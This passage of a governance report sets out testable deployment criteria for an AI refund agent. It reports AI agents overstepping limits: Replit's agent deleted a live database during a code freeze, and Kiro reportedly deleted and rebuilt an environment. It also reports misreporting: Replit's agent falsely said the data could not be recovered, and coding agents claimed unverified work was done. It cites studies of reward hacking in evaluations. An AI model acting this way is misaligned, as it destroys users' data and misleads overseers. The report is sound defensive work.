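The retailer will often already have a mechanism that seems suitable. Its payment service, for example, has recorded clerks' refunds for years, so the team may regard logging as solved. Cuneo and colleagues sort such mechanisms into four states: sufficient, partially sufficient, absent, and not yet demonstrated. In their banking example, the bank's payment services are sufficient for its existing business, but their connection to the new assistant is not yet demonstrated. The retailer's payment log is also not yet demonstrated. It may be good enough, but nobody has yet tried to use it to explain one of the agent's refunds.

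"Not yet demonstrated" is a useful entry on a review form because it gives reviewers something accurate to write when they don't know whether a criterion is met. If the only options are "met" and "not met", a reviewer who has no reason to think a control is broken will tend to write "met".

Some checks may have no replacement. A clerk may notice that a customer is writing about an order for someone who has just died, and quietly skip the usual questions. If the retailer cares about such cases but cannot build a reliable way to find them, it can narrow the agent's scope so that clerks still handle them, or accept in writing that it will handle them worse.

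### The parts of a criterion

With the mechanism named, someone can write the criterion. It needs seven parts, shown here for the $50 limit.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Property | What must be true | The payment service rejects any refund above $50 that the agent requests |
| Scope | For which system and which cases | The agent version under review, all order types, the payment service as configured for live use |
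| Threshold | Where passing ends and failing begins | Not one refund above the limit goes through |
| Test | How someone finds out | The tester requests refunds slightly above the limit, in another currency, and in several parts on one order |
| Evidence | What the reviewers will see | The payment service's own record of every attempt |
| Tester | Who runs the test | A payments engineer who neither works on the agent nor reports to its team |
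| Expiry | When the result stops counting | After any change to the agent's tools or the payment service, and after six months in any case |

Cuneo and colleagues give a similar list, which includes the workload under which the test must hold. Workload is easy to forget, but a log that keeps every record of ten test refunds may drop some records at 1,000 refunds a day.

A team has to set the threshold before it sees the result. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, apply this to an earlier decision, whether to build an agent at all. In one example, a hospital team considering an agent to coordinate patients' discharge must commit in advance to a figure, such as a 20% reduction in delays over 90 patient episodes. They argue that without such a figure the decision to use an agent "cannot be falsified", and that committing to one prevents people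 from inventing reasons afterwards. Ebersole's experiment gives the argument some support, but Arora and colleagues developed their templates with two experienced practitioners and have not yet tried them on real systems.

A threshold also means little without an exact test. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, analysed 45 working sessions between a developer and a coding agent to measure how often the agent changed code and handed it back with the last change unchecked. The first version of their classifier gave a rate of 42.1%, but it missed many of the ways the agent checked its work, such as running the edited script or opening the page in a browser. After they corrected the rules, the rate for the same sessions was 25.1%. If a company had set its limit at 30%, the agent would have failed under the original rules and passed under the corrected ones.

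The evidence should come from the system that carried out the action, because an agent's own account may describe what it attempted rather than what happened. Khan and Kumar K S found that 40 of 3,548 requested file changes never succeeded, so a log that recorded changes when they were requested would have shown those 40 as done. The refund agent could similarly tell a customer that the money is on its way when the payment service has rejected the refund. The reviewers should therefore ask for the payment service's records and compare them with the agent's log.

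An independent tester guards against engineers who describe the log they have already built. A large company can use its internal auditors. A small one may have to ask someone from finance to spend an afternoon choosing cases, which is less rigorous but still much better than letting the team choose them. A company that buys its agent should not rely on the supplier's tests either. Arora and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that 25 of 30 deployed agents had no public results from internal safety evaluations.

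A passed test applies only to the version tested, but teams often leave out the expiry because the result seems permanent. When a supplier upgrades the model, the agent may become better at reading messages but worse at recognising when to pass one to a clerk. Arora and colleagues therefore want each upgrade to trigger new tests of the limits on the agent's authority and its rules for involving people, as well as its accuracy. A fixed expiry date is also useful because customers, fraud and refund policies change even when the agent does not.

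Seven parts for each of a dozen mechanisms is a lot to write, but several criteria can share a tester and an expiry, and one afternoon of attempted refunds can supply evidence for three or four of them. If the list is still too long, the agent is probably replacing more human judgement than the team had realised.

### Three conditions for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer's draft approval form contains three conditions: "adequate logging is in place", "the agent performs reliably" and "human oversight is maintained". All three are sensible wishes. The first could become:

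> For every refund the agent pays, the log contains the customer's message, the order data the agent read, the policy rule it applied, the amount, the agent version and the payment service's confirmation. An internal auditor draws refunds at random from the payment service's records and reconstructs each one from the log, without help from the team. If the auditor cannot reconstruct any one of them, the agent fails. The auditor's reconstructions go into the evidence file. The result expires after six months, or sooner if the agent, its tools or the log format changes.

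The auditor draws the sample from the payment records because a sample drawn from the log would miss any refund that was never logged. The auditor also works without the team's help, because an engineer who remembers how the system works can fill gaps in the record from memory without noticing, and that engineer may have left by the time a customer complains.

The retailer might add a condition for what happens if logging fails later. In the fictional bank described by Cuneo and colleagues, losing a required payment control or the durable record of actions blocks all new payments. Under the same rule, the refund agent could not keep working through a weekend with no record of its actions.

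The criterion "the agent performs reliably" doesn't specify which mistakes count. Paying a refund that the policy forbids costs the retailer money, while refusing a legitimate one costs the customer money and may drive them away. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error and can hide a small number of very bad ones, such as refunds paid to the wrong person.

> The agent decides past refund requests it has not seen, without paying anything. The shares of refunds it would wrongly pay and wrongly refuse each stay below a limit that the heads of finance and customer service signed before the test. It directs refunds only to the original payer. Two experienced clerks who cannot see the agent's answers determine the right decision for each request. An analyst outside the team selects the requests, runs the test and records every decision with the version of the agent that made it. The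 result expires after six months, or sooner if the model, the instructions or the refund policy changes.

The limits need numbers before anyone can use this criterion. Those numbers depend on how serious each kind of mistake is and on how many requests the retailer can test, since a short run without errors is weak evidence of a low error rate.

Human oversight, the third condition, is the hardest to rewrite because almost any arrangement that involves a person meets it. A manager who receives a weekly summary would qualify, and so would a clerk who can see every refund but can't stop any. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when a person must approve something. The retailer also has to decide what a person must be able to do once the refund agent pays by itself.

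> Whenever the agent can pay refunds, a named person on duty can block all its payments without help from the team or cooperation from the agent. An internal auditor calls that person at a time the team does not know in advance and asks them to block the agent's payments on the live system. The agent fails if nobody responds, or if the payment service accepts a refund from it after the time limit set in this criterion. The evidence is the time of the call and the payment service's records. The result expires after three months, or sooner if the duty arrangements or the payment connection changes.

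This version tests only the ability to stop the agent. Whether the person on duty would notice that the agent needs stopping requires a separate criterion. The drill may also reveal other problems, for example that the agent runs overnight, when the duty manager is off shift. The retailer can fix that cheaply before approval.

All three criteria are must-meet, so a good score for accuracy cannot make up for a failed stop drill.

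### What published frameworks leave open

Companies will find few ready-made criteria like these, because most published frameworks list the subjects to cover without setting thresholds.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners come closest to providing a list of prerequisites. An appendix to their guidance names 18 things an organisation should do before it implements agents, none with a numerical threshold. Some are still easy to test. For example, the agencies want temporary credentials that expire when a job is complete, which a tester can check by trying the credential after the job ends. They also want organisations to use only components whose owner "fully understands" them. This is harder to test, because an owner is unlikely to admit to not fully understanding a component.

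Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written a framework for organisations that deploy agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes the framework's four areas of advice: limiting risks at the outset, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users to act responsibly. For instance, a company should define "significant checkpoints" at which a person must approve an action. "Significant" has the same weakness as "adequate", but the framework leaves the company to define it, and the resulting list of checkpoints could be quite precise.

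IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) says the new version includes industry feedback, best practices and case studies on subjects such as multi-agent systems and people's tendency to trust automation too much. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that more than 60 companies gave feedback, and lists Google, Tencent, Workday and PwC among those in the case studies. Case studies can give specific detail that general rules cannot. In one on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, IMDA recommends running the off-switch on a separate control system that the agent cannot tamper with, a setup that a tester could check in an afternoon.

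The US standards institute NIST recommends a more procedural approach, in which organisations set minimum performance thresholds and review them as part of a go or no-go decision on deployment. This is in effect a gate with criteria, and again the organisation has to supply the numbers.

*Soei* is the exception. Khan and Kumar K S, who work at Intel, propose five levels of autonomy for coding agents and specify what evidence each requires. An agent that only suggests code needs none. Before it may hand back edited files without approval at every step, it must back each claim of finished work with an independent check or clearly flag the claim as unchecked, and its records must contain no passwords or similar secrets. Before it may run sessions that build on one another, at least 95% of its claims of task completion must be backed by a check. In the 45 sessions they studied, 42.2% were.

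| Source | Condition | Can an agent fail it as written? | What the organisation has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate | Credentials expire when the job is complete | Yes | A tester and a date |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Teams regularly test their response to incidents | Only if they never do | An interval and a standard for passing |
| MDDI | People approve actions at significant checkpoints | No | A list of the checkpoints |
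| World Economic Forum | Nobody can bypass the controls in normal operation | Yes | The bypasses that a tester should attempt |
| World Economic Forum | The agent meets the thresholds for its level of risk | No | The thresholds |
| Khan and Kumar K S | At least 95% of completion claims have a check behind them | Yes | A reliable way to recognise a check |

Khan and Kumar K S can offer numbers because they deal with one kind of work, in which software can often detect whether anyone tested the result. The numbers are still proposals, and the data come from what they describe as a pilot study, of one developer using one product. Their classifier is also not yet precise enough for gate decisions, which they think need a precision of at least 95%. In their audit, its precision was 96.7% for one of its two labels but only 83.3% for the other.

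The other authors have to cover everything from photo archives to payroll. An error rate of 2% might be fine in an archive, but in payroll it would give one employee in fifty the wrong salary. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners have a further reason for caution, because a number based on existing tests of agents' security could give false comfort. They consider those tests immature, sensitive to small changes in wording, and only partly representative of real use.

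The framework may also omit an acceptable error rate for a less technical reason. Singapore's ministry stresses that people remain ultimately accountable for what agents do. If it published a rate, companies could treat the figure as permission and stop asking whether it suited their customers. This is a guess about the ministry's motives, but since the framework sets no limit for the refund agent, a gatekeeper should not accept "We followed the framework" as the full justification for the one a company chose.

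### A precedent from the road

Governments sometimes set hard prerequisites for machines that replace a person. California issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering them to the public. Its 2012 law on autonomous vehicles required companies to show, before testing on public roads, that they could pay $5 million in damages. Before public use, each car also needed a separate device that captured sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision. The data had to be stored in a form nobody could overwrite and kept for three years.

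A car can fail this logging condition because it specifies which data must be kept, how much, in what form and for how long. A requirement for "adequate crash records" would have been far easier to satisfy. The legislators could write the logging condition without knowing how often the cars would crash. The $5 million requirement is just as clear, but it only protects victims after an accident.

The precedent is weaker on independence, since the law let the manufacturer certify that its own car had the device. The law also covered only one type of machine on public roads, where people can roughly agree on what a serious failure looks like. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has revised its detailed rules since then, so anyone borrowing figures should take them from the current text. The form of the condition carries over to the refund agent, especially the idea that the record must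 survive the event it is meant to explain.

### Box-ticking and rigidity

Explicit criteria can lead people to satisfy the wording and forget the purpose. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S point out an example in their own prototype, which records that a check ran after the agent's last edit but not whether the check passed. A coding agent could fail a test, announce that the work was finished, and still count as verified.

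Vague criteria also have this problem, because a team can tick a box marked "adequate" with even less effort. Criteria about results are a better defence. Producing a document called "incident response plan" is easier than stopping the refund agent during an unannounced drill. It also helps if the tester chooses the cases and the team learns of them only afterwards. A team that knows the auditor may pick any refund has little choice but to keep good records of all of them.

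Some box-ticking will remain, and criteria cover only the failures someone anticipated, so reviewers still need the right to refuse approval for reasons outside the list. The number of criteria also matters. The World Economic Forum advises organisations to match the detail of a profile to the risk. If a company sets the same forty conditions for a photo-tagging agent and a payroll agent, its staff will learn to fill in the forms without reading them.

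Strict gates can also hurt novel projects, which most need room to change. In *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products* (2008), Rajesh Sethi and Zafar Iqbal reported that strictly enforced gate criteria made projects less flexible, that inflexible teams learned less, and that novel products then did worse in the market. The same could plausibly happen with agents. A team that must meet criteria written in January may keep its January design in June, even after finding a better one.

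But their study was about products that have to win customers, and a gate for an agent controls only what the agent may do by itself. If the refund agent fails the gate, clerks must approve its refunds, but the team can still redesign it completely and keep learning in the meantime.

The delay still means that clerks go on reading 1,000 requests a day, customers wait longer for their money, and a competitor may launch first. A company can reduce these effects by writing criteria that describe what a system must do instead of which products it must use. The criterion "the team uses the company's standard monitoring tool" would block a team that had built something better, whereas "a person on duty learns of an unusual run of refunds within the time limit" would not. Cuneo and colleagues allow for this by letting teams record a justified alternative to a mechanism.

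The criteria will sometimes be wrong, particularly for the first agent of its kind. The refund team may find that the policy changes every fortnight, so a test result that expires with each change is never valid for long. The retailer should then rewrite the expiry rule, perhaps so that a result expires only when a change affects refunds of $50 or less. It should do so before the next test and record who agreed to it.

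## Conditions on logging, identity, permissions and recovery

Once the refund agent pays without a clerk's approval, four mechanisms replace much of the clerk's work: a log of the agent's actions, an identity of its own, permissions that limit what it can reach, and a way to stop it and undo its mistakes. All four should already exist while clerks still approve every refund. Approval is no safeguard if the agent can withdraw money from the payment service without it, and reviewers will use the log from that stage as their evidence.

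| Mechanism | Act with approval | Act autonomously |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The log shows what the clerk saw, what she decided and what the payment service then did | An outsider can reconstruct any refund, with no clerk's memory to help |
| Identity | The agent has its own account, separate from the clerk's | Every tool the agent uses receives and records that identity |
| Permissions | The payment service refuses a refund that no clerk has approved | The payment service checks each refund against the approved scope and refuses the rest |
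| Recovery | Staff can cut off the agent's access and correct a bad refund by hand | A person or an automatic rule can stop payments within a time limit, and staff have practised undoing a bad batch |

### What a log has to contain

An investigator usually opens the log weeks after the event, with a question such as why a customer received $45 for a $30 kettle. Six fields are normally enough to answer it.

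| Field | Question for the refund agent | How it goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent version | Which model, instructions and settings produced this refund? | The log gives the product's name, and the supplier has changed the model since |
| Instruction | What did the customer ask for, and by what route? | The agent's summary replaces the customer's message |
| Data read | Which order, policy and refund history did the agent see? | The log points to an order record that someone has since edited |
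| Tool calls | What did the agent ask other systems to do, and in what order? | The log keeps the last call and drops the failed attempts before it |
| Authorising person | Who approved the refund, or approved the agent to pay it? | Every entry names the same shared account |
| Result | What did the payment service actually do? | The log shows a request as if it had succeeded |

The log has to keep the prompt and data the agent had at the time, because running the same request again may not reproduce what it did. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical, partly because the model's output is random and partly because the data around it change.

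The data an agent read can matter more than what the model did with them. In March 2026, Amazon described an incident on its shopping site in which an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Investigators who know which page the tool read can correct that page. Otherwise, they might replace the model and leave the page for the next model to read.

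The "authorising person" field changes meaning between the two stages. While clerks approve refunds, the field names the clerk, and the log should also contain the proposal she saw, because her approval of a $20 refund does not cover a $45 one. Once the agent pays refunds alone, the entry should point to the gate approval that covers this kind of refund and to the agent's named owner.

The records also need a common reference number, because the agent's log, the order system and the payment service each cover only part of what happened. Without one, an investigator has to match entries by time and amount, which is unworkable on a day with several hundred refunds of similar size. Khan and Kumar K S found a similar problem when they tried to work out which of a coding agent's sessions had built on earlier ones. A rule based on timing found 6 of the 24 linked pairs, whereas tracing the files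 found all 24. The timing rule only looked for gaps of up to ten minutes, so a looser one would have found more pairs, though probably with more false matches.

More logging isn't always better, because long chains of reasoning and repeated context make an agent's logs large and hard to search. Logs can also be dangerous to keep. Khan and Kumar K S found 1,326 records containing what looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of the 45 coding sessions they studied, with roughly half of those records in the agent's own messages. They propose filtering records before storing them and keeping only references to the content.

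That would prevent the refund auditor from reading the customer's message, which the audit requires. The retailer could keep messages and order data in a separate store that few people can open, remove passwords and card numbers before storage, and put a reference to each item in the log. It would then have to delete the references and the content on the same schedule, or the log would gradually fill with references to deleted content.

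### The reconstruction test

A team should use software to check that the log entries for every refund have all six fields before it involves an auditor. But this check can't show whether the order data in the log are the data the agent read, or whether the entries make sense to someone who did not build the system. The consultancy Bain wants a record that a non-engineer can reconstruct afterwards, and the auditor's job is to attempt that reconstruction.

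The retailer's logging criterion, under which an auditor reconstructs randomly drawn refunds, still needs a sample size. Suppose the retailer wants at least 99% of refunds to be reconstructable. If the true figure were any lower, a random sample of 299 would contain at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So if the auditor reconstructs all 299, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that it has reached 99%. (At 1,000 refunds a day, 99% still allows ten untraceable refunds every day, and the retailer should decide beforehand whether it can live with that.)

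The refund agent's auditor reconstructs 290 of the 299 cases. The other nine refunds went through a payment tool that does not record the agent's identity, so the auditor can see that the refund was paid, but not whether this agent, another program or a member of staff paid it.

The criterion is unmet. The retailer may be unable to trace any refund made through that one tool, which, judging by the sample, would mean about 30 untraceable refunds a day, or 900 a month. A dishonest customer or employee who learned of the gap would have good reason to exploit it. Reporting "97% logged" would be accurate but misleading, because readers could assume that the missing 3% were scattered at random.

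A random sample can also miss a smaller gap. If another tool handled 3 refunds in every 1,000, the sample of 299 would have a 41% chance of including none of them. The auditor should therefore list every route by which the agent can pay and reconstruct a few refunds from each, in addition to the random sample. After the team repairs the faulty tool, the auditor needs a fresh sample of 299, because rechecking the nine would show only that the team had fixed those.

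Reconstructing 299 refunds at ten minutes each takes about 50 hours, which is a lot of work for an internal auditor. A retailer could accept a lower standard for $5 refunds and test fewer of them, but it can't claim the same 99% after checking only 30, even if it finds no failures.

### A log the agent cannot alter

If an agent can edit its own log, the log is weak evidence that the agent behaved well. Even an agent that isn't deceitful might delete log entries because a customer's message persuaded it to, or because it was clearing old files to save space. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a system hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

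The simplest arrangement is to have log entries written by the systems the agent uses. An agent that writes its own entries can record something false, even if it cannot edit the log afterwards. Teams can easily miss this problem because the storage is secure and an administrator can prove that it is.

Khan and Kumar K S describe a way to detect later changes to a log, including those made by people. Software calculates a short fingerprint for each new entry from its content and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes an old entry, the recalculated fingerprints for that entry and all later ones no longer match those in the log. When the researchers altered one record in the middle of a log of 42,398 events, their software detected the change. Checking the whole log took about a third of a second on a laptop.

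This protection takes little effort, but it has two gaps. Someone who controls the entire log can recalculate all the fingerprints, so the retailer should regularly copy the latest one to a place that neither the agent nor its team can write to. The method also can't reveal an event that was never logged, so the tester has to compare the number of logged refunds with the payment service's own count. If the service made 1,000 refunds yesterday and the log contains 985, fifteen are missing, even if all the fingerprints match.

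A tester can check the rest directly by using the agent's own credentials to try to edit a log entry, delete one and switch logging off. Each attempt should fail and leave its own record.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

For some agents, logging is also a legal duty. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. Companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law requires otherwise.

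The EU has postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the rules on high-risk systems will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Refunds for online orders are not on the list, so the refund agent is probably outside these rules, but an agent that screened the retailer's job applicants would probably be covered.

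A company that must comply with the Act will still need its own criterion. The Act requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't set a sample size or the share of actions that an outsider must be able to reconstruct. A retailer with the refund agent's log could argue that the log records events automatically, but the nine refunds would still be untraceable.

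### A separate identity for each agent

If a new agent runs under the account of the employee who set it up, the log doesn't show which of them issued a refund. The agent also inherits all of the employee's permissions, and nobody can revoke its access without locking out the employee too. Teams may still be tempted to do this because the employee's account already works.

As long as clerks approve refunds, the record of each refund should identify both the agent that proposed it and the clerk who approved it. When the agent pays refunds without a clerk's approval, every tool that handles the request has to pass along the agent's identity, which the retailer's faulty payment tool fails to do. If a chat assistant passes a customer's request to the refund agent, the record should name both the assistant and the agent.

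The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys. They want the organisation to keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't on it. They also want someone to compare the register with the agents actually running, which will sometimes reveal a forgotten pilot project whose keys are still valid.

The agencies recommend temporary credentials, which limit what an attacker can do with a stolen key. This limit matters because an attacker using a trusted agent's identity leaves records that look legitimate, so the log alone may not expose the theft.

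Credentials can spread without anyone stealing them. Replit, whose AI agent builds apps for customers, used to copy the database connection whenever a customer duplicated an app. The original and the copy would have looked like separate projects to the customer, but according to Replit they used the same database. Replit says it shut down the last of these shared databases in June 2026.

The identity test takes an afternoon. The tester disables the refund agent's account and checks that this agent stops while every other agent keeps working. If another agent stops too, the two were sharing an account. The tester then tries an expired credential and sends a refund request that claims to come from a different agent. Some systems log whatever agent name the caller supplies, so the log looks complete even though anyone can forge the name.

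### Permissions that hold when the agent ignores its instructions

The refund agent's permissions should cover only what its scope of approval allows. While clerks still approve refunds, the payment service should restrict the agent further by rejecting any refund that lacks a clerk's approval.

The system that receives a request has to enforce the agent's permissions and check them every time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a support agent that looks up customers' accounts. The company connects it to another firm's scheduling tool without reviewing the tool's privileges, and grants broad access at startup. An attacker takes over the scheduling tool. Because the agent relies on permissions granted at startup, the attacker can use sensitive account functions, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request could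 have stopped the attacker at the first account.

The tester should check permissions using the agent's credential, without going through the agent itself. This means listing everything the credential allows, comparing the list with the scope, and sending the forbidden requests directly to the order system and the payment service. Asking the agent to break a rule mostly measures whether the model can be persuaded, and the result may change with the next model. The test has to use the live configuration or an exact copy, since test systems often have their own permissions.

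An instruction gives little protection, as an incident in July 2025 showed. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent. He had declared a freeze on changes and, by his account, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, admitted to ignoring an instruction not to proceed without human approval.

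The agent was nominally acting with approval, but in practice it was acting autonomously because no system blocked commands that Lemkin had not approved. He also had not realised that development and live use shared a single database. An enforced limit on what the agent could change was the missing prerequisite.

In a post quoted by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", wrote that it "should never be possible", offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. The company began to separate development databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring earlier versions, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

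Replit's documentation now states that the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. A tester can check this condition by having the agent attempt a write. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly, which a test of direct deletion alone would miss. If the agent deletes a column in the development database, Replit applies that change to the live one when the customer publishes the app. Replit first flags changes that could remove data and waits for the customer's approval, so the protection depends on the customer reviewing them carefully.

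The widely repeated explanation that the agent had "panicked" came from the agent itself, after the event. A language model can produce a plausible explanation for a failure whether or not it has any record of the cause. This one also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not get his data back, a claim that was easier to check. Investigators should test an agent's explanation against the log.

### Amazon and the Kiro outage

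In December 2025, a tool that shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers what they are spending went down in one region. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Engineers had reportedly let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes by itself, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Kiro reportedly had the same permissions as the engineer operating it, and no second person had to review the change.

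Amazon rejected much of this in a reply that *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates to about 20 February. The company blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It called the event extremely limited, saying that it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It also called the Financial Times's claim that a second outage had affected AWS "entirely false".

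The two accounts disagree about blame and scale, but both describe an access control that failed. If the role was misconfigured, as Amazon maintains, a person or system could do more than the company intended, and a gate with a permissions test might have found the problem. Even if the cause was user error, it is relevant to the gate because it means a prerequisite was not met.

Amazon has a point that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. But companies often give experienced engineers more access than they need and rely on them to hesitate before deleting something that customers use. An agent that inherits an engineer's role gets the same access, but the company can't count on it to hesitate. Companies therefore have a good reason to give agents narrower permissions than the people who run them, even where the agents make no more mistakes than they do.

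Afterwards, Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It has since denied reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. Both can be true if the peer review applies to everyone. For the refund agent, such a review would mean that a clerk again has to approve refunds, so a retailer that wants the agent to pay them without approval has to rely on the narrower role.

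### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

Bain argues for drills on the grounds that "an untested stop-and-rollback is not a control". The retailer has already written a criterion for an unannounced stop drill. The time limit in that criterion should be based on how much money the retailer is prepared to lose.

The refund agent usually pays about 42 refunds an hour, so a ten-minute delay in stopping it costs at most about $350. But a faulty agent may work faster, and if the only cap is 1,000 refunds a day, it could pay out $50,000 in those ten minutes. If the payment service also limits it to two refunds a minute, it can pay out at most $1,000 in that time. The rate limit reduces the possible loss more than a faster response would, and customers would hardly notice it, since a refund can wait a few minutes in a queue.

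Timing should end when the payment service accepts the last refund, which may be well after someone presses the stop button. Payments may be waiting in a queue, or a second copy of the agent may be running on another server. A credential may also stay valid until it expires, unless the payment service checks on each request whether someone has cancelled it. The tester needs to see that refunds have stopped, because the team's demonstration will usually show only that the agent has.

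Undoing the damage is harder, partly because people use the word "rollback" for different things. Restoring last week's version of the agent prevents further mistakes but corrects none of those already made. Restoring the order database to its state at 9 a.m. removes the agent's errors but also every order customers have placed since then. The retailer usually needs a list of the affected refunds so that staff can correct only those, and that list has to come from the log.

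The Replit case shows that a working recovery feature can be of little help to a user who doesn't know it works. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, and he believed it for a time, although The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that included the database. He eventually recovered the data himself, and a single rehearsal beforehand would have shown him that he could.

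Someone who sees the old code return after a rollback might reasonably make the opposite mistake and believe that the data have returned too. In Replit's current version, a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default, and the customer has to restore the live database separately. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on the Core plan can restore live data from the past seven days. An error that nobody notices until the eighth day is then permanent, so a company should compare the period it can restore with the time it normally takes to notice errors.

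A criterion for the refund agent could combine these points.

> An engineer from outside the team introduces a faulty refund rule on a copy of the live systems and runs a day's requests through the agent. Staff who do not know what the engineer changed must stop the agent, list every refund the rule affected, correct the order records without losing legitimate orders, and list the payments they could not have recovered. They fail if either list is incomplete or they exceed the time limit the heads of finance and customer service signed beforehand. The evidence is the engineer's record of the affected refunds and the staff's two lists. The result expires after six months, or sooner if the order system, payment service or log changes.

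Some actions can't be reversed, even with recovery drills. Once a refund reaches a customer's account, the retailer can ask for it back but may not get it, and nobody can unsend a message that wrongly accuses a customer of fraud. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend sorting an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Their examples of actions that need a person's approval include deleting critical records and resetting a system.

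The team can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. If the payment service holds the agent's refunds for two hours, staff who notice a fault in that time can cancel the payments instead of trying to recover the money later. Most customers won't notice the delay, because card refunds already take days to arrive. If an action can't be delayed, the maximum loss should be small enough for the retailer to write off, or a clerk should keep handling it.

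The retailer also has to decide how to serve customers while the agent is off. Bain suggests falling back on simpler rules or on people. For the refund agent, that means clerks, who would have to process 1,000 requests a day. If the retailer has moved its clerks to other work, the person on duty may hesitate to turn the agent off, so the drill should run long enough to show whether anyone can handle the queue.

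## Conditions on evaluation and the evidence of reliability

The log lets an investigator trace a bad refund, and the off-switch limits how many more follow. Reviewers also need to know how often the refund agent will be wrong once clerks stop checking its decisions. They can learn this from an evaluation, a repeatable test that compares the agent's decisions with the correct ones.

Reviews often merge two conditions on evaluation. The agent must score well, and the organisation's evaluation must be able to give a bad agent a low score. Suppose the refund team reports that the agent decided 200 out of 200 past requests correctly. If all 200 came from customers who returned an unopened item within a week, an agent that paid every request would also have scored 200, so the result would give reviewers almost no evidence that the agent is reliable.

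The retailer will also need to rerun the evaluation on every later version of the agent. The evaluation is therefore infrastructure, like the log, and a team can present a perfect score without having built one it can rerun.

### Testing the evaluation

The most direct test of an evaluation is to run it on agents that someone has broken on purpose. An engineer from outside the team makes several faulty versions of the agent. If the agent handles refunds, one version might apply a 60-day return period when the policy allows 30, another might never check whether the parcel arrived, and a third might refund the full price of a discounted item. The engineer gives the versions neutral names, and the person running the evaluation has to find the faulty ones. The batch should also include sets of decisions that experienced clerks agree are right, since an evaluation that rejected everything would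 catch every fault.

Some planted faults should be rare. If a fault affects one request in 1,000, a random set of 200 requests has an 18% chance of containing an affected one, so the evaluation will usually miss the fault however carefully the clerks mark the answers. The tester can add requests that trigger such faults, but then the error rate in the test no longer estimates the rate in real use. A simpler approach is to keep a random set for measuring the error rate and a separate set of difficult cases for catching known faults.

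Past incidents are a good source of difficult cases, because an agent that gets one wrong would probably have repeated a mistake the company has already made. The retailer can use refunds that clerks refused, payments that customers disputed with their bank, and complaints that turned out to be justified. Each case needs the original message, the data as they stood on the day, and the decision the retailer now considers right.

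An evaluation can catch every planted fault and still be unreliable. One that detects only 74% of such faults would catch ten out of ten about 5% of the time. Catching thirty out of thirty would support a detection rate of at least about 90%, but only for the kinds of faults the engineer thought to plant.

Professional evaluators have checked their own tools in this way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that staff ran the monitor on cheating they had already identified by hand, to estimate how much it missed. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, compared two detection methods in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Each method missed cases that the other caught, and METR would have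 had no sign of these misses if it had used only one.

The retailer could turn this into a criterion of its own.

Before the agent's test, an engineer from outside the team prepares ten faulty versions of the agent, two sets of correct decisions and 20 requests based on past incidents. The analyst who runs the evaluation does not know which versions are faulty. The evaluation fails if it passes a faulty version, rejects a correct set or incorrectly marks any answer to an incident request. The evidence is the engineer's sealed list of faults and the analyst's results. The result expires after six months, or sooner if the test requests, the marking method or the refund policy changes.

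If the evaluation itself fails, the agent's score should not count for or against it. The team has to repair the evaluation and run the agent again.

### Offline tests, shadow running and limited live use

A team can collect evidence in three steps, each closer to real use than the one before.

| Step | What the agent does | What a good result supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Decides past requests on a copy of the systems | It handles known kinds of request, including rare ones the tester adds | New kinds of request, faults in live data, customers' reactions |
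| Shadow running | Decides today's requests, while only the clerks' decisions take effect | It handles the current mix of requests, with live data and at full volume | Anything that follows from its own decisions |
| Limited live use | Pays a small share of the refunds by itself | The whole chain works, from the message to the payment | Rare errors, and behaviour at full volume |

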